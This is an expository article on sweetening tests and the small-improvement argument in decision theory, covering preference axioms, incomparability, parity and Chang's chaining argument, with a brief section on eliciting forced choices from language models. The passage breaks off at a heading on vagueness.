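# Sweetening tests of incomparability and the small-improvement argument

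## Preference, indifference and incomparability

The small-improvement argument, used in philosophy and decision theory, concerns pairs of options that a person does not rank. In a standard example from *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) describes a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, specified so that neither looks better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but does not seem to make it better than the career in philosophy. Defenders of the argument conclude that the two careers were not equal, because if they had been, even a small raise should have made the legal career the better of the two.

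A sweetening test runs the same idea as an experiment. A researcher finds two options, A and B, between which someone shows no preference (the base pair), adds a small improvement (the sweetener) to A, and asks the person to compare the improved option, A+, with B. In the career case, A is law, B is philosophy, and A+ is law with $1,000 more. A person who prefers A+ to A but still does not prefer A+ to B is insensitive to sweetening. Researchers have given such tests to people and, more recently, to language models. Interpreting the results requires a few terms that decision theorists use more strictly than most people do in conversation.

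### The relations and the axioms

Strict preference, written A ≻ B, means the agent ranks A above B. Indifference, written A ∼ B, means the agent ranks the two as exactly equal. That is a stronger claim than the everyday "I don't mind which", because someone might also say that after failing to reach a view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists four properties that logicians usually take to be part of the meaning of strict preference (≻) and indifference (∼). Strict preference is asymmetric (if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A). Indifference is symmetric (if A ∼ B, then B ∼ A) and reflexive (A ∼ A). Finally, an agent who prefers A to B is not also indifferent between them. A further assumption is needed to guarantee that one of the relations holds between any two different options.

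The assumption is easiest to state with a third relation, weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Logicians often start from weak preference and use it to define strict preference and indifference, which leaves four possible cases for any pair.

| Does A ≽ B hold? | Does B ≽ A hold? | The agent's attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Prefers A (A ≻ B) |
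| No | Yes | Prefers B (B ≻ A) |
| Yes | Yes | Is indifferent (A ∼ B) |
| No | No | Neither prefers one nor is indifferent |

Completeness is the axiom that incomparability never occurs. For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A; equivalently, A ≻ B or A ∼ B or B ≻ A. Economists commonly assume completeness, which is also part of Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The axiom is doubtful as a description of daily life. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best need not rank the other four, and she may never do so.

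The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in an agent's preferences: those that would close in exactly one way if the agent learned more or thought longer, those that could close in several ways, and those that will not close at all. Its example of the last kind is the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. An observer cannot tell the three kinds apart at the moment of choice, which is one reason a missing preference is hard to interpret.

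The other relevant axiom is transitivity. Weak preference is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z. Transitivity is defined the same way for strict preference and indifference, with ≻ or ∼ in place of ≽. The small-improvement argument relies on a mixed version, PI-transitivity (P for preference, I for indifference): if X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z. With A+ as X, A as Y and B as Z, this gives the expectation behind the test, that an agent who is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A will also prefer A+ to B.

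Transitivity of weak preference entails PI-transitivity. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z. Then X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, so X ≽ Z by transitivity. If Z ≽ X also held, then Y ≽ Z and Z ≽ X would give Y ≽ X, which contradicts X ≻ Y. So X ≽ Z holds and Z ≽ X does not, which means X ≻ Z.

Transitivity is also disputed. A classic counterexample has a thousand cups of coffee, numbered by how many grains of sugar they contain, from 0 to 999. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened is presumably indifferent between any two neighbours, yet she clearly prefers cup 0 to cup 999. The case also violates PI-transitivity. She prefers cup 0 to cup 999 and is indifferent between cups 999 and 998, so by PI-transitivity she should prefer cup 0 to cup 998. Repeating this step implies that she should prefer cup 0 to cup 1, which she cannot tell apart from it. Some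 philosophers take such cases to show only that human senses are too blunt for ideal rationality, and many economists treat full transitivity as a condition of being rational at all. The career case differs from the coffee case in at least one respect, since anybody can tell apart two salaries that differ by $1,000.

### Betterness and preference

Chang's career case is about which career is better, but it could equally be about which career somebody prefers. Betterness and preference are different relations, and the small-improvement argument has a version for each.

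Preference is an agent's attitude, whereas betterness is a relation between options, or between their values, that can hold whatever anyone wants. One career may be better than another for a person who has no preference between them, or who prefers the worse one. The logic is much the same, and completeness and PI-transitivity have exact counterparts for "better than" and "equally good". Philosophers often write these relations as > and =, and use ≻ and ∼ for preferences. But the preference version of a claim requires a rational agent whose attitudes follow the pattern, while the value version requires two options that actually stand in that relation, and a person's judgement that they do could be wrong.

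Some philosophers connect betterness with preference. According to the latest version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses "X is better than Y" as the claim that reason requires one to prefer X to Y. On such an analysis, facts about value are facts about which preferences are rational, not which ones people actually have, so an experiment on choices bears on betterness only indirectly.

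A claim that one thing is better than another must also specify the respect in which it is better. Chang points out that "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete until someone adds whether the comparison is about creativity, chess or spelling. She calls the missing item the covering consideration, and writers in this field usually shorten it to "with respect to V". It can combine several qualities. "Goodness as a career", for example, may be no more than a list of what counts: the salary, the interest of the work and the time it leaves for a family. This matters for test design because a subject who compares A with B on enjoyment and then A+ with B on income has answered two different questions.

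"Preference" has several meanings. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Thomas Raleigh notes that economists often equate a preference with what a person actually chooses, while other writers mean what the person would choose, or a mental state that causes and explains the choice. He cites McGraw, Warren and Boven, who counted thirty definitions in use. The small-improvement argument may be more or less persuasive depending on which definition is used. On the strictest behavioural reading, to pick an option is to prefer it, so a person who finally signs up for law school has preferred law, and a single choice rules out incomparability. The mental reading allows for incomparability, since people often pick something without ranking it above the alternative, but an experimenter then has to infer the attitude from the behaviour.

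### Incomparability and incommensurability

Two options are incomparable in the broad sense when neither is better and they are not equally good. The corresponding case for preferences, in the bottom row of the table above, is an agent who prefers neither option and is not indifferent between them. In a narrower sense, strict incomparability, no comparative relation holds between the options. The two senses differ only if there are comparative relations besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", as Chang argues in proposing a fourth, parity. A successful small-improvement argument rules out only the three familiar relations, so it establishes incomparability only in the broad sense.

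Incommensurability, whose root meaning is the lack of a common measure, is often distinct from incomparability. The ancient Greeks, who had no irrational numbers, could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side but could not state the ratio of the two lengths. Similarly, someone can be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without there being any fact about how much better. Such options have an order but no shared cardinal scale, so no common unit measures the distance between them. Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, reserves "incommensurable" for options that lack such a scale and uses "incomparable" for options that cannot be compared at all. On her usage, incomparable options are always incommensurable, since things without an order cannot share a scale, but many incommensurable options can be compared.

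The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work started much of the modern debate, uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, for options where neither is better and they are not equally good. Other authors disagree about this usage, and it has changed even within one reference work. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recommends "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale, and the encyclopedia's spring 2025 edition still follows that usage. In the newest text of the entry, "incommensurable" instead means that neither option is better and they are not equally good, which is broad incomparability, and "incomparable" means strict incomparability. A claim that two goods are "incommensurable" can therefore be a modest remark about measurement or a denial that anyone can rank them, and readers need the author's definition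 to know which is meant.

Chang also sets aside a third failure, noncomparability, in which the covering consideration does not apply to the items. Fried eggs and the number nine are noncomparable in beauty of sound, but this is not a hard choice, and it never arises in practical reasoning.

### Origins of the argument

Accounts of the argument usually start with a 1974 article by Ronald de Sousa, who put it in terms of preferences. In the passage that Raleigh quotes, a woman seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and $1,000. Everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000, yet she does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue either, and de Sousa would rather call the alternatives incomparable. (The sweetener there is $500, half of the original sum, so "small" has been used loosely from the start.) The idea is older than de Sousa's article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a hint of it to Leonard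 Savage's work of 1954 and a full version to a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. In 1986 Raz moved the argument from attitudes to rational judgements of value, using a choice between careers in law and in music, and according to Boot he named the pattern a "failure of transitivity". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it in the same decade to moral requirements, asking whether one of two conflicting duties must be the stronger or the two equally strong. In 1997 Chang reviewed seven kinds of argument for incomparability and judged this one the most powerful, though she thought that it pointed to a fourth relation instead. Her 2002 article gave it its current name, the small-improvement argument.

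### How a language model makes a choice

Everything so far applies to any agent with preferences. Whether a language model is such an agent can wait until the tester has a way to get it to choose.

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

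In a forced choice, the tester describes two options, labels them "A" and "B", and instructs the model to answer with one letter, so the next token determines the choice. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.46 and "B" a probability of 0.44, with the remaining 0.10 spread over tokens that are neither answer. Leaving those out, the choice probability, written p(A over B), is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.44), or about 0.51. A tester who can't see the token probabilities can instead ask the same question many times and count the share of answers that name "A". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model's picks favour the most likely token. Near zero, the model gives the same answer almost every time, and at higher values its answers vary more.

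In a forced choice, an agent must pick an option even if it ranks the options as exactly equal or has no ranking of them. A tester might see a choice probability near one half in either case.

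## The small-improvement argument and its premises

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish an agent who ranks A and B as exactly equal from one who has no ranking of them. The two agents may look alike in a forced choice.

### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises. The table states them for betterness and for preference, followed by the derivation.

| Step | Value version | Preference version | Basis |
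| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A is not better than B | The agent does not prefer A to B | Premise |
| 2 | B is not better than A | She does not prefer B to A | Premise |
| 3 | A+ is better than A | She prefers A+ to A | Premise |
| 4 | A+ is not better than B | She does not prefer A+ to B | Premise |
| 5 | If X is better than Y, and Y and Z are equally good, then X is better than Z | If she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, then she prefers X to Z | Premise (PI-transitivity) |
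| 6 | Suppose that A and B are equally good | Suppose that she is indifferent between A and B | Supposition |
| 7 | Then A+ is better than B | Then she prefers A+ to B | 3, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | So A and B are not equally good | So she is not indifferent between A and B | 7 contradicts 4 |
| 9 | Neither option is better, and they are not equally good | She prefers neither option and is not indifferent | 1, 2 and 8 |

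Step 7 applies PI-transitivity to A+, A and B, in that order. The result contradicts premise 4, so the supposition in step 6 must be false.

The argument uses premises 1 and 2 only in its last step. If A+ is better than A, A+ is not better than B, and PI-transitivity holds, then A and B are not equal. Premises 1 and 2 then rule out the usual explanation of an inequality, that one option is better. So a reader who suspects that one career is in fact better than the other can still accept that they are not equal.

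To refute completeness as a requirement of rationality, the preference version must also assume that a fully rational agent could have the attitudes in rows 1 to 4, and that rationality requires PI-transitivity. An irrational agent can have any preferences, so her lacking a ranking doesn't show what rationality requires. Someone who has the attitudes in rows 1 to 4 may be violating PI-transitivity.

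Some versions of the argument do not explicitly assume PI-transitivity. In a 2017 paper, Chang relies on a substitution principle: if two items are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in comparisons in that respect. If A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good, she can replace A with B and get the same contradiction. Raleigh points out that this principle entails PI-transitivity, so the argument still depends on it.

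Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter went further and presented a version of the argument that, they said, needs only the rules of first-order logic. They write "x = y" for "x and y are equally good" and then swap x for y. Raleigh objects that the equals sign in logic means that x and y are the same thing. Whatever is true of Cicero is true of Tully, because Tully is Cicero. But law and philosophy would be two careers even if they were equally good, so swapping one for the other requires the further assumption that equally good careers are interchangeable in every comparison.

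### The original cases

In *The Good and the True* (1974), de Sousa describes a "fairly virtuous wife" who weighs her virtue against money. He writes her preferences as $1,000 = V = $1,500, where V is her virtue, although $1,500 > $1,000. He presents this as a violation of the transitivity of indifference. If she were indifferent between her virtue and each sum, she would have to be indifferent between the two sums, but she prefers $1,500.

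He also remarks that the axioms would require her to prefer $1,500 to virtue by the same margin as she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. The argument does not need a claim this strong, because PI-transitivity concerns only the order of the options. If she were indifferent between virtue and $1,000, PI-transitivity would imply that she prefers $1,500 to virtue, but not by how much.

Raz turned the pattern into a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. The third option need not be an improved copy of one of the first two, although that is the easiest kind to construct. Chang adapted his example in her 1997 essay, comparing a career as a clarinettist with one as a lawyer and raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars.

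Raz calls the pattern a "failure of transitivity", which can mislead because the argument works only if PI-transitivity holds. "Not better than" is the relation that fails to be transitive. A+ is not better than B, and B is not better than A, yet A+ is better than A. "Better than" may still be transitive.

Chang's own favourite example compares Mozart and Michelangelo as creative geniuses, and involves neither money nor a choice. The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007), which relays a summary by the philosopher S. Matthew Liao, sets out the case in steps. Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo. Mozart+, who has some small improvement that bears on creative genius, is better than Mozart. (He might, for example, have written one more fine quartet.) But Mozart+ is not better than Michelangelo. All three comparisons are with respect to creative genius.

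The argument must compare the items in a single respect, which led to an objection to premise 3, that A+ is better than A. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner suggested to Chang that an extra $1,000 may make law a better *legal* career without making it a better career, so that the respect of comparison shifts partway through. Chang answers with two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law, neither of which is the better legal career. Adding $1,000 to the public interest salary clearly makes that career a better legal career than it was, but it still does not seem better than the corporate one.

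### "Not better" and "I cannot tell"

The more serious doubt concerns the three negative premises: that A is not better than B, that B is not better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. Donald Regan, a legal philosopher, argued against Raz that people are in no position to make these judgements, because the options are very different and therefore hard to compare. On his view, a careful person can conclude only that she does not know which relation holds.

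Suppose that the career in philosophy is better than the one in law, by as much as $5,000 of salary would be worth, but nobody can see this. A person who compares the two finds no winner, and she still finds none after adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Her reports fit the argument exactly, but premise 2 is false because philosophy was better all along. The careers are still unequal. Now suppose instead that they are exactly equal. Law with $1,000 more is then better than philosophy, but by too little for her to notice, so premise 4 is false. Her reports are the same as before, but the argument's conclusion is wrong.

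Chang's first reply uses a judgement on which the person making it is an authority. Someone tastes a cup of sharp, pungent coffee and a cup of soothing, fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. If she knows everything relevant about how the drinks taste to her, it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee may be fading by the time she drinks the tea, a problem he reported having with whiskeys. Chang responded by changing the example to two dresses, both in view at once, and asking which the person likes better.

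A sceptic can accept all this but hold that taste is special, because nobody has the same authority over which career is better, or which distribution of wealth is more just, as over their own tastes. Chang replies that a single successful case is enough to show that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not always cover the possibilities. That case would establish the general thesis, but a tester still would not know whether one of the three relations holds between a particular pair of careers.

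For harder subjects she describes a hiring committee that has to decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more philosophical talent in published work. The members read everything, argue about it and collect opinions from around the world, then judge that neither has shown more talent than the other. According to Chang, they have positive evidence that neither is better, rather than just a lack of evidence that one is. She adds that careful people often make such judgements. Anyone who says these judgements are always mistaken needs to explain why the mistake is so common.

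The committee's research supports premises 1 and 2 better than it supports premise 4. Months of reading may well show that neither candidate is far ahead, but that need not be evidence against a small lead. The committee must also judge that Aye with one more good article would not be better than Bea, which requires excluding a lead as small as one article. So the committee case does less than Chang suggests to rule out exact equality, which the argument has to refute.

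Chang's last reply avoids particular pairs. In the 1997 essay she imagines all pairs of careers in a black box. Without looking inside, one can reasonably believe that at least one pair fits the pattern. This belief depends on an intuition about what careers are like in general, not on anyone's skill at comparing a given lawyer with a given clarinettist. Regan would presumably not share that intuition.

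### Conflicting reasons

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection in *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010). The preference version relies on the claims that a rational agent can have the attitudes in rows 1 to 4 and that rationality requires PI-transitivity. Gustafsson and Espinoza argue that there may be reasons to believe each claim, but that these reasons conflict and so do not support the two claims taken together. Similarly, if one thermometer reads 18 degrees and another in the same room reads 24, each is some evidence for its own reading, but nobody has any reason to believe both.

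Such a conflict could arise in the career case. It seems reasonable not to prefer law with $1,000 more to philosophy, presumably because $1,000 is too little to settle a choice between such different lives. But a person who ranks the two careers as equal could reason the same way. If she too may reasonably disregard the $1,000, then rationality does not require PI-transitivity, so the reason for thinking the agent's attitudes rational also undermines a principle the argument needs.

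Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that a defender can avoid the conflict by modifying one of the premises. In the example above, the defender would need a reason to disregard the $1,000, and that reason would have to be available only to people who do not rank the careers as equal. The great difference between the careers might be such a reason, but it is easy to confuse with the smallness of the sum, and most presentations of the case encourage the reader to rely on both.

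### Transitivity or completeness

Raleigh's objection is simpler. The four judgements about A, B and A+ are inconsistent with PI-transitivity and completeness taken together, so anyone who accepts the judgements must give up at least one of the two principles. The usual argument gives up completeness, but Raleigh shows that it is just as easy to keep completeness and give up PI-transitivity. If completeness holds, an agent who prefers neither A nor B to the other is indifferent between them. She also prefers A+ to A but does not prefer A+ to B, so PI-transitivity is false.

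A toy model makes the point concrete. Give each career a score for pay and a score for interest.

| Career | Pay | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 7 | 4 |
| Law with a small raise | 7.1 | 4 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 7 |

One agent prefers one career to another only if it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on one. She is indifferent between them only if both scores match. She prefers law with the raise to plain law, and she has no preference between philosophy and either version of law. Her preferences satisfy PI-transitivity but are incomplete.

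Another agent adds up the scores. When two careers are equally interesting, she takes the better-paid one. Otherwise she is indifferent unless the totals differ by more than half a point. She too prefers law with the raise to plain law, since it pays more and is equally interesting. Plain law and philosophy total 11 points each, and law with the raise totals 11.1, so she is indifferent between philosophy and either version of law. Her preferences are complete, and they violate PI-transitivity. Both agents would give the same answers if asked which option they preferred in each pair.

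Raleigh therefore calls the argument a red herring. It persuades only those who already have a reason to keep transitivity and drop completeness, and that reason, rather than the argument, justifies their choice. He also notes that an orthodox decision theorist can keep both principles by denying, as Regan does, that a fully rational agent could have the four attitudes.

The best reply appeals to the meaning of "equally good". If two careers have exactly the same value, then whatever is better than one is better than the other. An opponent who keeps completeness has to call law and philosophy equally good while admitting that an improved law career is not better than philosophy. The opponent is then no longer using "equally good" to mean exactly equal, so the argument's conclusion that the careers are not exactly equal still stands. The same is true of the agent with the half-point margin,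 who is "indifferent" between careers with different totals.

Raleigh anticipates part of this reply and answers it by citing Larry Temkin, who suggests that value may be essentially comparative. On that view, an option's value depends on what it is compared with, so two options could be equal in one comparison without being interchangeable in others. According to a review of *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Temkin argues that transitivity conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and that it is not true simply because of what "better than" means, but he does not urge anyone to abandon it.

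In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield disputes the step from comparative value to intransitivity. The value of a fine meal might depend partly on which other meals were available. But if the menu is fixed, each meal could have a single value, and single values are transitively ordered. A sweetening test changes the menu, because it presents A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B as three separate choices.

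Another traditional defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less money and nothing in return. Take the agent who is indifferent between philosophy and law at either salary. She starts with the better-paid law career, swaps it for philosophy, and swaps philosophy for the lower-paid law career. She then pays $100 to return to the better-paid one, so she ends where she began but $100 poorer. But an agent who has no ranking of law and philosophy could make the same trades, so this pump gives no reason to prefer one diagnosis to the other.

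Raleigh notes that some money pumps against intransitive preferences purport to show that the agent *must* make the losing trades, whereas those against incomplete preferences show only that she *may*. The stronger pumps assume completeness, however, so this difference does not favour transitivity. Arif Ahmed and others reply that an agent who foresees the whole series of trades can refuse to start it, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have since designed a pump to work even on agents with foresight.

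Completeness also has independent defenders. According to Risberg and Carlsson (2024), Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl base some of their arguments on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. In the career case, suppose the standard for a good career is set so that law with the raise just meets it and plain law just misses it. If philosophy meets the standard, it is better than plain law, contrary to premise 2. If philosophy misses it, law with the raise is better than philosophy, contrary to premise 4. Risberg and Carlsson answer the arguments from this principle and defend the possibility of incomparability. One natural reply is to deny that philosophy must either meet or miss so precise a standard.

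Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness, and he cites the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Raleigh's criticism of the argument as a free-standing refutation of completeness seems right, but it has less force against the narrower claim about exact equality. An experimenter can also check whether the same subject obeys PI-transitivity when the options are plainly comparable, which a philosopher cannot do by reflection alone.

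### Why the improvement must be small

The improvement has to be small because of premise 4, that A+ is not better than B; the derivation itself does not limit its size. If the lawyer's salary rose by a million dollars a year, most people would agree that law was now the better career. One would expect that result whether the original careers were equal or incomparable, so it would be uninformative. The improvement also cannot be too slight to matter, because premise 3 would then be false.

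The abstract version of the argument, which Chang offers to readers who distrust judgements about particular cases, depends more on the improvement being small. It starts with two very different items, X and Y, such that adding enough dollars to X makes it better than Y and removing enough makes it worse. Chang assumes that a single dollar cannot turn X from worse than Y into better than Y. The argument then runs as follows.

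1. Line up versions of X a dollar apart, from one that is worse than Y to one that is better.
2. If every version were either worse or better than Y, a single dollar would somewhere make the switch. So some version, X*, is neither.
3. Suppose that X* and Y are equally good. Then X* plus fifty cents is better than Y, and X* minus fifty cents is worse.
4. Those two versions differ by one dollar, so a dollar has made the switch after all. X* and Y are therefore not equally good.

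The assumption would be plainly false if the amount were a million dollars instead of one. Even with one dollar, the reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into a non-heap. Chang argues separately that vagueness is not responsible.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument excludes equality without identifying the relation that holds instead. Chang's 1997 essay illustrates this with two philosophers, Eunice and Eunice*, who are almost exactly alike, except that Eunice* is slightly more proficient technically and writes slightly less clearly. Neither is more talented than the other. Eunice+ is a little more talented than Eunice, but it does not follow that she is more talented than Eunice*. The case satisfies all the premises, so Eunice and Eunice* are not equally talented.

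Yet it would be odd to say that two such similar philosophers cannot be compared. Chang concludes that they stand in her fourth relation, parity. Others can accept the same premises but explain the case by vagueness. In a later essay, Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with that explanation.

Eunice and Eunice* are at least close, and a huge improvement to Eunice would surely put her ahead. If even a huge improvement to one option in some other pair did not put it ahead, closeness could not be the reason. Chrisoula Andreou examines arguments from such cases in *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*. These arguments look more promising than the small-improvement argument, but Andreou says in a talk that there seems to be a way around them too. Two options that cannot be ranked may still be comparable in a coarse way, as both positive, both negative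 or both fairly neutral.

Andreou thinks some cases go further, because a single option combines a positive and a negative feature and does not fit even this coarse classification. For example, an operation might restore a violinist's sight but end her ability to play. She might be unable to call the prospect good, bad or roughly neutral, even if the prognosis for her sight were much better. Andreou suggests that if incomparability exists at all, the interesting phenomenon lies within an option, not between two of them. On that view, a tester would do better to begin with options that the subject cannot classify even on their own than with two attractive careers.

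## Parity, incomparability, vagueness or ignorance

Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity, seem to satisfy the premises of the small-improvement argument. Philosophers have four main explanations. Perhaps no comparative relation holds between the two artists (incomparability), or a fourth relation holds besides "better", "worse" and "equally good" (parity). It may instead be indeterminate which of the three familiar relations holds (vagueness), or one of them may hold without anyone being able to tell which (ignorance). Everyone except the defenders of a fourth relation accepts what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two items are comparable, one is better than the other or they are equally good.

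### Strict incomparability

Raz's view that the two items are incomparable follows from the small-improvement argument and the Trichotomy Thesis. The argument rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good", and according to the thesis these are the only comparative relations. In the case of two careers, Raz would attribute the incomparability to the lack of a common measure for pay and a pleasant workplace.

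Chang's main worry about this view is that people give reasons for choosing one career over another, but if the careers are incomparable, it is hard to see how everything that matters could support choosing one of them. Raz answers that the agent only has to check that both options are "rationally eligible" and can then settle the matter by will. Chang replies that if the will is one more reason, it was already among the things that mattered, so appealing to it again counts it twice. If it is a brute want, it can justify a choice only when little is at stake.

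Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, defends Raz by arguing that a fourth relation would not help. Suppose careers in law and philosophy are on a par, as Chang believes. Then reason permits either choice, because neither is worse, and requires neither, because neither is better. It still matters which one a person picks, because they are not equally good. All of this is also true if the careers are strictly incomparable.

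Chang (2005), in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that parity nevertheless has practical consequences of its own. As Boot reports her argument, whether someone may choose an option that is on a par with another can depend on her earlier choices. A person who has turned down law with a raise in favour of philosophy should not then swap philosophy for law without the raise. Boot replies that people with incomparable options must avoid the same loss. He adds that Chang has since told him that the will also plays a part in choices between options on a par. Boot's reply seems right, and it matters for testing because if parity and strict incomparability permit and forbid the same choices, watching choices will not reveal which of them holds.

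### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang compares her opponents to someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". That person would have to call two equally good items incomparable, and most people would say that she had overlooked a relation. Chang thinks that those who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" make a similar mistake. On her account, two items are comparable if some positive truth holds about how they relate. It is not enough to list ways in which they do not relate, as "neither better nor equally good" does.

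To show that there is a positive truth about Mozart and Michelangelo, she introduces Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She then links Talentlessi to Michelangelo by a long series of possible sculptors, each differing slightly from the next in one respect. Suppose, for illustration, that a sculptor's creativity consists of originality and mastery of form, each scored out of 100.

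| Sculptor | Originality | Mastery | Comparable with Mozart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S0 (Talentlessi) | 5 | 5 | Yes, clearly worse |
| S1 | 6 | 5 | Yes, because S0 is |
| S2 | 6 | 6 | Yes, because S1 is |
| … | … | … | … |
| S179 | 95 | 94 | Yes, because S178 is |
| S180 (Michelangelo) | 95 | 95 | Yes, because S179 is |

Every step after the first row uses what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. It concerns pairs of items that differ greatly in the qualities that matter, such as a composer and a sculptor. If two such items are comparable, a small change to one in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Applying the principle 180 times leads to the conclusion that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart. According to the small-improvement argument, neither is more creative than the other, nor are they equally creative. So they must stand in some fourth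 relation, which Chang calls parity.

The argument relies on the idea that one point of originality is too small a difference to make a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart incomparable with him. It does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, the chain would be unnecessary, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo.

Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. If each state is represented by a pair of numbers, one for each of two people, then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. But raising the first person's score in the second state by one point gives (10, 10), which is comparable with (10, 9) because it is better. Chang therefore restricts the principle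 to cases in which one quality can make up for a shortage of another.

Chang also considers chains in which something new appears partway. A lawyer's salary might rise in small steps from $82,000, which she gives as the median American income, to $515,600, the average for the richest 1 percent of households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which may matter in its own right. If so, the steps do not just add more of the same thing, and the principle does not apply. Chang replies that one can sometimes give the earlier careers a little of the new value too, or build chains from both ends. In any case, she needs only one pair with a suitable chain.

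### Objections to the chaining argument

The argument in the table above resembles a familiar bad one. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with £1 million is not rich. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument is probably a sorites of this sort. Chang points out that its form alone does not show that the argument is bad, because mathematical induction has the same form and is sound. The question is whether "comparable with Mozart" is vague in the way "rich" is.

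Chang suggests that "comparable" is not vague in the way "rich" is, because things can be more or less rich but not more or less comparable. She also argues at length that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative than". Elson grants this for the sake of argument and replies that the vagueness could be elsewhere. Perhaps Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi is definitely comparable with Mozart, but there is no sharp line in the chain of sculptors between them where comparability begins. Some sculptors in the middle of the chain would then be borderline cases, even though Mozart and Michelangelo are not. The Small Unidimensional Difference Principle would look compelling for the same reason that the premise about one more pound does.

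Suppose instead that the line is sharp, so that S90, say, is comparable with Mozart and S91 is not. The chaining argument is then not a sorites, but its principle rules out the opponent's view. Only a defence of the principle could persuade the opponent, and the chain would add nothing. Elson accepts that he has not shown that the argument is a sorites, or that there is no such thing as parity, because nobody can dismiss its conclusion as obviously false, as one can with the penniless millionaire.

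Boot attacks the principle directly with two careers that he scores for salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, while career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment. Career C, at the bottom of the chain, scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment. C is clearly worse than B, because it is worse in both respects. But once C's salary rises above 5 on its way to A's, each career is better in one respect. Comparing them then requires a trade-off between salary and environment, which Raz thinks is impossible.

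Chang could start the chain higher, with a version of C that pays slightly more than B. Boot replies that if the extra pay is only a few cents, people can ignore it, so they still do not have to trade money against surroundings. Their ability to compare the careers when the difference is trivial does not show that they can do so when it is substantial. He calls this mistaken inference the "insignificant amount fallacy". If the extra pay is not trivial, calling B clearly better already assumes that such trade-offs are possible.

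The best reply is that some of these trade-offs are surely possible. A career that is wretched in almost every way but pays a little better than B is worse than B, and it would be odd to insist that nobody can know this. Boot responds that reason settles such a choice but not the choice between A and B, and for Raz and several others that may be just what separates comparable options from incomparable ones. Assuming that comparability survives the change begs the question. He concedes that Chang could say something similar about her opponents.

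Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, makes the same charge and adds that the principle allows very little incomparability. This is because most excellent things of one kind are clearly better than terrible things of another, and a chain of small steps usually connects the terrible things to excellent ones. These objections seem too strong for the chain to count as independent evidence of parity, although they don't refute parity itself.

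In her positive description of parity, Chang says the difference between two items on a par is real but favours neither, like the 345 miles between London and Glasgow. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance is a property of pairs. One city can be further north than another, but it cannot have more distance. He instead defines parity using only "better than". X is "almost better" than Y if X is not better than Y, but either everything better than X is better than Y, or everything worse than Y is worse than X. Two items are on a par if neither is better and some third item is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one while the other is almost better than it.

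Carlson does not argue that any items stand in this relation. But he brings out an assumption that matters for testing, namely that items on a par have somewhat similar value. If law and philosophy are on a par, anything *much* better than law is also better than philosophy. So a small raise may not put law ahead, but a large enough improvement should.

### Vagueness

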